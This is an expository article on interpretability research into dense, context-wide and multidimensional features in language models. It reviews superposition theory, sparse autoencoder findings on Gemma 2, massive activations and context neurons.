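# Dense, context-wide and multidimensional features in neural networks

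## The sparse one-dimensional feature model and its assumptions

In research on neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French or a word naming a bridge. Many interpretability researchers hope to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs by listing a network's features and following what the network does with each. Most theory on the subject starts from a simple model in which a feature is a single number that is zero on nearly all inputs and has its own fixed direction in the network's internal space. Dense, context-wide and multidimensional features fit this model badly. Dense features vary on almost every token, context-wide features hold through a whole document, and multidimensional features need a plane or a curve rather than a line.

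### The residual stream and features as directions

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. The running total is called the residual stream, and d is its width. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, according to the Gemma Team's report *Gemma 2* (2024). Its vocabulary holds 256,128 tokens, each with its own starting vector, so there are about 111 vectors per dimension before any layer adds information about meaning, grammar or context.

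*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the account of features that later theory largely adopts. In this account, each feature has a direction, and the network represents the feature by adding some multiple of that direction to the activation, the vector of numbers at a given point in the network. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction one could add or subtract. A feature can be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from the feature's value to the activation, has to be linear.

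Feature directions need not line up with the d coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would give a model that behaves identically, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. The definition of a feature is also not quite settled. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and tentatively defined a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

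### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. When one feature is on, a reading taken along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it.

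To see whether training produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect. It compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the feature directions. In the synthetic training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training weighted errors more heavily for features treated as more important. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when none were ever zero. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

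*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the smallest case to show why sparsity matters. Two features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and they share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h estimates f₁, and the positive part of −h estimates f₂. Both estimates are right unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are 0. This happens with probability p², so the estimates explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear estimate explains half the variance, however rare the features are. Sparsity therefore helps here only because the nonlinear step removes the interference between the features.

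Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that the pentagons and other polygons would. They found these shapes almost too elegant.

### The model written out

The additive feature model puts all this in one line:

a(x) = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + f_m(x)v_m

Here a(x) is the activation on input x, the v's are m fixed unit vectors in d dimensions, and the f's are the feature values. When m is larger than d, the features are in superposition. The equation alone assumes only that the features' contributions add up and that each feature keeps its direction regardless of which others are active. The sparse one-dimensional model makes further assumptions, which can fail separately.

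The model assumes that every fᵢ is a single number, which theorists often restrict to 0 or 1. It also assumes that each fᵢ is non-zero on only a small share p of tokens, and that at most k features are non-zero on any one input, where k is called the sparsity level.

People call both rarity and the cap "sparsity", but either can hold without the other. Suppose a network has 100,000 features, each on for one token in 2,000, so that an average of 50 are on per token. If the features are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 7, so it would almost never exceed a cap of 90. But real features are not independent. A legal contract presumably switches on a group of them at once, and the count could then go well past 90 even though each feature is still rare. Conversely, ten features that are on for every token violate rarity but raise the required cap k by only ten.

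Authors use different versions of the sparsity assumption. Elhage and colleagues made features rare but did not cap the number active at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the same toy model, measures sparsity by the mean number of active features. The theorems on computation require a cap.

### How large the interference is

To read feature i, take the dot product of the activation with its direction:

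vᵢ · a = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ times vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the desired value and the sum is the interference. Suppose the directions are random. If the axes are chosen so that vᵢ lies along the first, then vᵢ · vⱼ is the first coordinate of vⱼ. The d squared coordinates of vⱼ add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. Positive and negative signs are equally likely. An overlap therefore has mean zero and a typical size of 1/√d. If k other features are on, each with value 1, their contributions are independent and the variances add up to k/d. The standard deviation of the reading error is √(k/d).

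For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the error at k = 50 is √50/√2,304, or about 0.15, compared with a signal of 1.

Whether 0.15 is small depends on how many readings have to be correct. Suppose a feature counts as "on" when its reading exceeds 0.5. A feature that is off then causes a false alarm when its error exceeds 3.4 standard deviations, which happens in about one reading in 3,000. Across 100,000 features, that gives about 34 false alarms per token, compared with 50 features that are actually on. At k = 10 the error is 0.07 and there are almost no false alarms. At k = 500 it is 0.47, about as large as the threshold.

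The total number of features, m, does not appear in √(k/d) and matters only because a larger m means more readings that can go wrong. If the active features have values other than 1, the sum of their squares replaces k, so one feature with value 5 disturbs the others as much as 25 features with value 1.

Choosing the directions more carefully than at random would not reduce the mean squared overlap much. Shi and colleagues derive that, for m directions of length 1, the squared overlaps between distinct directions must sum to at least m(m − d)/d. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the mean squared overlap is therefore at least about 0.9/d, compared with 1/d for random directions.

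The estimate is an average, and the worst case is far worse. If 50 overlaps all had the typical size of 1/48 and the same sign, they would add up to 1.04, more than the signal. For a single linear map to read every possible combination of k features correctly, the width must grow almost as k², a result that Shi and colleagues review. Compressed sensing, which searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the whole activation, needs a width proportional only to k times a logarithm, provided the directions meet certain conditions.

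### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the feature directions in a trained language model, as they do in a toy model, so they have to estimate them from activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a widely used tool for this. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives a list of numbers called latents, often many times longer than d. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its latent. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the latents, so that only a few are non-zero on any token. Some versions instead keep only the largest few latents. If the additive model describes the network, researchers hope that the solution with the lowest loss gives each feature one latent, with its dictionary direction pointing along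 vᵢ.

There is evidence that SAEs work when the true features are known. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge describe training an SAE on sparse mixtures of artificial features. The SAE recovered the original features almost exactly. Their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. Later SAEs were much larger. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that extracted about twelve million interpretable features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to text in several languages and to images.

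SAEs are hard to use as evidence for the sparse one-dimensional model because they have that model built in. An SAE pairs each direction with one number, and training penalizes every nonzero number. Whatever the network represents, the output is a list of scalars that training has pushed towards sparsity, although some latents are still active on a large share of tokens. Good evaluation scores do not settle whether the model is correct either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

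### What the theorems on computation assume

So far, the features only have to be recoverable after they are stored. A network must also compute new features from old ones, and the main theorems about this computation use the strictest form of the model.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) assumes that every feature is 0 or 1 and that at most k features are on for any input, with k fixed as the number of features m grows. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. A simple network does this with one neuron per pair, about m²/2 in total, since ReLU(fᵢ + fⱼ − 1) equals 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its threshold so that it fires when at least two of them are on. The average of the neurons connected to both features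 in a pair then approximates their AND. Other active features also make some of these neurons fire, but if few features are on, few neurons fire wrongly, and the average is within a chosen error ε of the correct value.

When the input features are themselves in superposition, a layer of about √m neurons is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ε². (The abstract gives the looser figure m^(2/3) for this task, but the theorem in the body has √m.) For deep circuits, the construction alternates computing layers with layers that clean up the accumulated error, and the width grows as m^(2/3). These results describe only how width grows, and the factors they omit can be huge. One of the bounds, for inputs that each have their own coordinate, contains the eighth power of log m, which Shi and colleagues calculate to be about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, so the theorem gives no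 usable number for a layer of 2,304 dimensions.

Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of neurons any network needs. They too use Boolean features, and allow only two inputs to be on at once. If one architecture must be able to compute *any* ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with the weights determining which list it computes, then the weights must hold enough bits to specify the list, which is on the order of m′ log m′. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while n dimensions can *store* exponentially many. The bound holds even if the network gets a fixed fraction (below one half) of the relevant inputs wrong. It is also nearly tight, because they construct a network of about √m′ · log m′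 neurons that computes the ANDs exactly and can be chained layer after layer.

Hänni and colleagues compute about m²/2 outputs with roughly √m neurons, far below Adler and Shavit's lower bound. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Adler and Shavit require an architecture that can compute any list of pairs, so the weights must record which list was chosen. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't need to record a choice. The bound applies to a whole family of functions, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons.

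Adler and Shavit acknowledge several limits of their results. The functions they study are structured and Boolean, so they leave out the continuous quantities in modern models. They also assume severe sparsity. The construction extends to v active inputs, but the overhead includes a factor of v · 2^v, which is about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ for the 50 active features of the Gemma example. The lower bounds are sharpest when the outputs come in a set order, so they may overstate the difficulty of tasks where order does not matter. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge similar limits concerning binary values and sparsity. Based on the evidence available in 2024, they also considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks is sparse at all.

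### Four cases, and one that cuts across them

A feature can be rare or dense and, independently, one-dimensional or multidimensional, which gives four cases. SAE studies usually call a feature dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

| | One-dimensional | Multidimensional |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | a named landmark, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | the day of the week |
| **Dense** | a direction that regulates the entropy of the output | the character position in a line |

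Only the landmark is both sparse and one-dimensional, as the model assumes. The entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the next token, can be raised or lowered with one number, but it is relevant at nearly every token, so it isn't sparse. The day of the week comes up rarely, but its seven values are arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The character position in a line of wrapped text fits neither assumption, because it has a value at every token and its values lie along a curve rather than a single direction. Elhage and colleagues left multidimensional features to an appendix.

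The table has no cell for context-wide features, because it counts activity over all tokens and ignores how that activity is distributed among them. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a body of text come from German documents. The feature "this text is in German" is then a single number with p = 0.02, so it counts as sparse, just like a feature that marks some punctuation sign on a scattered 2% of tokens. Inside a German document, however, it is active at every token and always takes up one of the k places. If its value stays the same, so does its interference with any other reading, fⱼ times vᵢ · vⱼ. When a later layer averages over many positions, the errors from scattered features tend to cancel because they change from token to token, but the error from the German feature does not shrink.

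## Dense features: signals that vary on a large share of tokens

The density of an SAE latent is the share of tokens on which it is active, meaning non-zero. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 100 active per token, the average density is 0.6%. But SAEs trained on language models usually contain a small group of latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have disagreed about whether these latents reflect something in the network or are a side effect of how SAEs learn.

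### Offsets, large variances and variables

A direction can look dense because it carries a constant, because it has a very large variance, or because it holds a variable with a meaningful value on every token.

A feature's value on a token is μ + u, where μ is its average over all tokens and u is the token's deviation from that average. The interference it adds to the reading of another feature i is μ(vᵢ · vⱼ) + u(vᵢ · vⱼ). The μ term is the same on every token, so a later layer can subtract it with a fixed bias. An SAE can do the same with its decoder bias, a constant vector that it adds to every reconstruction. A feature that always has the value 5 therefore uses almost none of the network's capacity, and no latent has to represent it.

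A few tokens can, however, produce a large variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in the residual stream lies along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the share was 97% with all positions included and 3% without the first position of each text. Almost all of the variance came from one token per text with an enormous value. For example, if one token in 128 has a component about 65 times as long as the typical variation in all other directions together, that component alone accounts for roughly 97% of the variance.

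The sparse model has difficulty with a variable that changes from token to token and that later layers use nearly everywhere. No bias can remove the interference from such a variable. Neither a latent's density nor the variance along its direction is enough to show that the latent corresponds to one.

### Removing the dense subspace and training again

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether density comes from the activations or from the training of the SAE. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B (the last layer, counting from 0) and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set every activation's component in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the span of an equal number of non-dense latents.

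Very few dense latents appeared in the SAE trained without the dense subspace, while the control had about as many as before. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training would not remove them.

The experiment is good evidence that something in the residual stream gives rise to dense latents, because a training procedure that produced them regardless of the data should have produced them again. It is much weaker evidence about what that something is, and it does not show that each dense latent is a variable the model uses.

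A latent can be dense without any dense variable behind it. Suppose 200 unrelated features, each present on one token in 1,000, all have some component along the same direction. A latent that responds to any of them is active on about 18% of tokens, and removing the direction would remove the latent, just as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind, and they consider it an open problem to distinguish these from latents that track a dense variable. The control also matched the number of latents removed, which does not guarantee that it matched the variance removed. If SAEs tend to form dense latents wherever the variance is large, a difference in the variance removed could produce the same result.

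Even where the dense variables are real, individual latents may not match them. Suppose a network has K variables that are active on every token, with values f and directions in the columns of a matrix V. For any invertible K × K matrix R, the values Rf with directions VR⁻¹ add up to exactly the same activation. Sparsity usually determines which version an SAE learns, because most recombinations make more values non-zero. Here all K values are already non-zero, so sparsity gives little reason to prefer one version over another. As expected, an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

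Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that explain the network's computation. The retraining experiment supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. Claims higher on the scale require intervening on the network itself.

### Two latents for one line

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score for each latent i:

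sᵢ = the maximum over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is a latent's encoder vector, d is its decoder vector, and cos is cosine similarity. If a latent has a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors are both nearly opposite to its own, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two copies of the same latent would also score near 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for duplicates and found none. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2, in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, and for two types of SAE.

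The reason is mundane. A latent cannot be negative, so one latent covers only half of a line through the origin. To represent a quantity t that can have either sign along a direction v, the SAE needs

t·v = ReLU(t)·v + ReLU(−t)·(−v)

At most one of the two terms is non-zero on any token, so the pair takes up two dictionary entries but no more than one of the active places per token. A single latent could represent the whole line if the decoder bias were at one end of it, but that latent would be active on every token, whereas both latents in a pair can be inactive when t is close to zero. A count of dense latents may therefore include each dense direction twice.

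### What the dense latents respond to

For the rest of their analysis, Sun and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. They sorted the dense latents into groups with automatic tests. The best-supported group concerns the entropy of the model's output.

The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Some directions in the residual stream hardly affect any logit. Sun and colleagues found them with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which orders directions by how much the matrix scales them, and treated the last ten as a near-nullspace. Earlier work had shown that much of the residual stream's norm lies in such directions, which would be surprising if the residual stream served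 only to predict the next token.

For each latent at layer 25, they calculated the fraction of its encoder vector's length that lies in the span of these ten directions. For a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, this would be about 0.07. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Of the remaining 65 or so, 75% are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE. The percentages imply a total of between 100 and 125 dense latents. That is under 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates ten or more of them.

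A network can use a varying signal that the unembedding ignores to adjust how even its output probabilities are. Just before the unembedding, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of its length. Extra length in an ignored direction doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it increases the divisor, so all the logits shrink and the probabilities become more even. If the ignored component is as long as the rest of the vector, the logits shrink by a factor of √2. A token that was 2 logits ahead of its rival, or 7.4 times as likely, is then 1.41 ahead, or 4.1 times as likely.

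Sun and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model. They fixed the residual stream's value along a latent's decoder direction at the value in the SAE's decoder bias, which removes the variation between tokens but keeps a constant offset. They did this for one latent of each pair that had more than 0.3 of its encoder weight in the near-nullspace, and for 50 random latents as a baseline. Ablating some of the nullspace latents changed the output entropy much more than ablating the baseline latents did. Ablating latent 14325 had the largest effect, and it lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they froze the RMSNorm divisor at its original value, as expected if the direction works mainly by changing the divisor. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite, 13748, also correlated strongly with the entropy.

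This is the clearest case of a dense latent that represents a variable the model uses. But some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these track other internal signals.

A second large group at layer 25 concerns spelling. Sun and colleagues projected each latent's decoder vector onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. In 114 latents, at least 90 of the 100 most strongly promoted or most strongly suppressed tokens began with the same letter. These *alphabet latents* concern the first letter of the next token, not of the current one. Of the 114, 21 were dense, and these made up about 20% of all the dense latents in that SAE. One for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens and one for M on 15%, while one for tokens starting with "br" was active on 0.6%. All seven dense examples that Sun and colleagues list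 have densities between 0.11 and 0.16, so they would count as sparse if the threshold were 20% instead of 10%. Dense alphabet latents appear only in the final layer.

In the early layers, many dense latents follow parts of speech. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical tag on every word. Single categories such as verbs predicted the latents poorly. A broad category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, AUC is the average of the share of tokens with the latent on that are meaningful words and the share of tokens with the latent off that are not. An AUC of 0.8 is decent but leaves much of the latent's behaviour unexplained.

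In each layer, one pair of opposite dense latents aligns with the first principal component, with an absolute cosine above 0.75. This pair persists when the sparsity or dictionary size changes, but it has no obvious interpretation. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components, so they do not simply reconstruct the directions of largest variance.

The remaining categories are latents that track position in a text and latents that stay on through a passage on one topic. All the categories together cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The mix of dense latents also changes with depth. The subspace they span is similar across layers 0 to 4, settles into a different one between layers 10 and 22, and changes again in the last few layers, where the number of dense latents rises.

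Similar evidence comes from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes instead of rebuilding an activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features in a transcoder with 30 million features. Brian Chen and Josh Batson, who did the work, had plausible interpretations for six, many of them related to syntax or tokenization, such as newlines, commas and likely ends of sentences. They were surprised to find any interpretable dense features in so large a dictionary, because they would have expected training to split them into rarer ones. They found no opposite pairs, and there was no reason to expect any, because two opposite vectors along a line do not correspond to two computations with opposite effects.

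### Massive activations

Researchers noticed unusually large directions well before they had SAEs, as Delisle and Tan recount. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between word representations in language models, which made it a poor guide to meaning. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described activations that are far larger than the rest, occur in a few dimensions on a few tokens, and hardly depend on the input.

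Later explanations suggest that these values serve a function. They attract attention to the tokens that carry them, which produces *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. Other researchers traced the values to individual weights in early layers, and removing one such weight can severely damage a model. Vision transformers have something similar in patches of plain background, which the network reuses as working space. If researchers add spare "register" tokens, the network uses those instead.

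Massive activations matter to the network, but they are mostly not dense features in the sense of variables that are informative on every token. They do distort SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents on each token, on the middle layers of ten models. In most of the models, the first principal component held more than 90% of the variance. To rebuild a value t along that component's direction v, an SAE can use one latent that points along v. It can also use two latents along (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, each with value t/√2, where w is any unit vector perpendicular to v, because the w parts cancel. Both solutions reconstruct the value equally well, so TopK training doesn't favor either one as long as the SAE uses no more than k latents.

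The solution an SAE reaches depends on its random initialization. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per model that together reconstructed the first component, and at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different initialization. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect when ablated were of this non-recurring kind. The two-latent solution has a total activation of √2·t, compared with t for a single latent, so a penalty on activation size should favour the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%.

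The dominant direction also inflates the share of variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. If the direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported unexplained share. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

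The Gemma 2 models, which supply most of the evidence about dense latents, are much less affected. In the 2B model, the first component holds 78% of the variance and 87% of the most important latents recur; in the 9B model, the figures are 70% and 92%. Delisle and Tan found exactly two latents closely aligned with the first component in the 2B model, which fits the pair that Sun and colleagues had found.

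### Is density an artefact?

Researchers had earlier suspected that dense latents were failures of optimisation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several dense latents that recurred across many SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. The ten densest often included two whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1, and the rarer of the two always seemed uninterpretable. The proposed explanation was that the rarer latent cancels spurious activations of the denser one. That would require both to be active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the members of a pair never are. The signed-line account doesn't require them to be active together.

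In a 2025 progress report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents per token (L0), which is the sum of all the latents' densities. A hundred latents at 50% density get the same penalty as 50,000 at 0.1%, since both add up to 50. The loss therefore doesn't discourage dense latents as long as they help reconstruct the activation.

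They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the density. For a latent with density p, the penalty becomes proportional to p + p²/p₀, where p₀ is the density above which the extra term is larger than the original one. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty increases by 1% for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens and becomes six times as large for one active on 50%. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, this largely eliminated high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents, weighted by how often each is active, tended to improve.

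Even if an SAE can do nearly as well without dense latents, the dense signals may still be present, split among rarer latents. For example, an SAE penalized for density could represent a variable that has a value on every token by using one latent for its value in computer code, another for its value in news reports, and so on. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the progress report about the penalty, raised essentially this objection, suggesting that the dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace and that splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's features. The team found it plausible that something like this was happening. They had already warned in their conclusions that the penalty might only break up uninterpretable latents into several equally uninterpretable ones.

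The two experiments are therefore compatible. The penalty shows that an SAE can encode these activations without dense latents, and the retraining experiment shows that the pressure to form such latents comes from a particular subspace, but neither is conclusive about any single latent.

A related worry is that researchers set the sparsity level wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that an SAE with too low an L0 gets a lower loss by learning the wrong features. In their simplest example, feature A is on alone for 40% of inputs, A and B are on together for another 40%, and neither is on for the rest. Each active feature has value 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points along A misses B whenever both are on, for an average error of 0.4. One that leans towards B, in proportions 0.6 to 0.4, has an average error of 0.154. They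 also proved that whenever some input has more active features than the SAE allows, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training will move away from it.

They estimate that an L0 of around 200 to 250 suits layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, while most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The estimate relies on indirect measures, chiefly how well the latents predict known labels, and some of the curves are flat over a wide range. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that too small a dictionary causes a similar mixing of correlated features, and that a sparsity penalty does not prevent it.

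This should lower confidence that any given latent, dense or sparse, has a clean meaning, but it is weak evidence that density itself is an artefact. In the larger simulation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, about 40 of the 50 true features were on for more than 10% of inputs, and an SAE with the correct L0 recovered all of them as dense latents. When L0 was too low, the latents for the most frequent features were among the worst affected, and parts of frequent features leaked into the latents of others. An L0 that is too low may therefore hide dense features at least as easily as it creates false ones. Counting dense latents at different L0 settings in Gemma would test this directly, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not do so.

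## Context-wide features: properties of a document present on every token

Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B stay on through a whole passage about one topic. Many other properties, such as a text's language, topic and genre, or who is speaking in a dialogue, also persist within a document but never appear in a list of dense latents, because few documents have them.

### Two frequencies

If documents have equal length, a feature's density over all tokens is p = q · r, where q is the share of documents that have the feature's property and r is the share of tokens in those documents on which the feature is non-zero. A context-wide feature has r close to 1. If its q is also close to 1, it is an always-on feature. In the earlier comparison of German text with a punctuation mark, both features had a density of 2%, but German has q = 0.02 and r close to 1, while the punctuation mark has q close to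 1 and r of about 0.02.

Any average over tokens depends only on the product of q and r, but the sparsity level k limits the number of active features on each token separately. Suppose a network tracks 1,000 context-wide properties, each true of 2% of documents. An SAE study would count every one of them as sparse, yet an average document has 20 of them, all active on every token. If the properties are independent, the number per document has a standard deviation of 4.4, and about 1% of documents have more than 30. If the 1,000 features were instead each scattered over 2% of tokens, the average would also be 20, but a high count would last only a few tokens instead of the whole document.

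Real properties cluster, which increases interference in documents with unusually many of them. Suppose the 1,000 properties came in 50 bundles of 20 that always occur together. The average would still be 20 per token, but 36% of documents would have none of the properties and 8% would have at least 60. A single direction could represent all 20 properties in such a bundle, but looser bundles would also spread the counts out. However, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference between correlated features can be constructive. For example, if legal subject matter and formal English usually occur together, a small positive overlap between their directions will push each reading the right way more often than not.

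Nor can a fixed bias cancel the interference from a context-wide feature, because that interference differs between documents.

### Context neurons

Early evidence for context-wide features came from single neurons. The feed-forward part of each transformer layer is made of neurons, each of which computes one number from the residual stream and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They expected context-wide properties to have their own neurons because these properties seemed important enough to protect from interference, and hard to store in superposition since several can hold at once. Phrases of a given length are easier to store in superposition because only one can end at any token, so their features are never active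 together.

To find such neurons, they averaged activations over each text and trained classifiers to predict its language, programming language or source from very few neurons. They found neurons that respond almost only to French, to Go code, or to US patents. These neurons appear to help distinguish the meanings of a shared token. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to it only in Go code. Even for these neurons, r is not exactly 1, because many of the code neurons switch off inside comments and the French neuron also responds to French names in non-French texts.

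Fixing one neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected the loss on other texts. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. The larger model may still use information about the language just as much, since it has about 524,000 neurons to the smaller one's 12,000, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that larger models can divide a coarse feature among several more specific neurons. The ablation therefore measures how much the model relies on one neuron, and is only weak evidence of how much it relies on the property.

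*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) reports 229 neurons that tracked German text in one model. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when ablated, but ablating one of them raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. On a test set of three-token sequences, the ablation raised the loss by disrupting later neurons, which combine the information that the text is German with the preceding tokens to predict the next one. These later neurons need that information at the token where they act.

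Attention heads can supply context-wide information because each head adds a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an older open model. These heads' attention is spread broadly and depends only weakly on what the tokens are. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head divides them by a total that depends on the whole text. For these heads the total is fairly stable, and Gibson replaced it with the value from a single sample text. The heads' combined effect on a neuron then becomes a sum in which each earlier token contributes a fixed amount multiplied by a weight for its distance.

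With this approximation, Gibson could read from the model's weights which surrounding words excite a neuron. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" increase its activation, while "color", "center" and "Texas" reduce it. The model thus recomputes this property at each token from many weak clues. The approximation is rougher for unusual texts such as program code, where the totals in some heads are far from typical.

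### Context-binding latents

Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose meaning, unlike that of the French and Go neurons, seems to change from document to document. These *context-binding latents* occur mostly in the middle layers. Each is active over long runs of consecutive tokens and appears to follow a specific idea in the text. They come in opposite pairs, and the active member of a pair often switches when the main topic changes. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

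To test whether the directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues generated three continuations of a text, one unsteered and two with the residual stream pushed towards one or the other latent of a pair. A language model then compared each continuation with the passages of the same text where each latent had been active, and judged which latent's passages it resembled more, or answered "unclear". Because the unsteered continuation may already favour one latent, they considered only cases where steering changed the verdict, and measured how often the change was in the intended direction. For several pairs, it usually was.

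They then had continuations judged against passages from other texts where the same latents had been active. For the 11 pairs that did best in the steering test, the share of "unclear" verdicts was 2% to 5% with passages from the same text and 53% to 80% with passages from other texts. These figures cover only the best pairs, so they don't describe dense latents in general. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a continuation shares names and vocabulary with its own text, which makes same-text passages easier to judge.

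Sun and colleagues consider two interpretations. In the first, each latent represents a general property that is too abstract for a person or a language model to name easily. The casino pair, for example, might separate background description from current events. The property would then have a fixed direction and meaning, as the sparse one-dimensional model assumes, and the high rate of "unclear" verdicts would reflect only how hard it is to describe.

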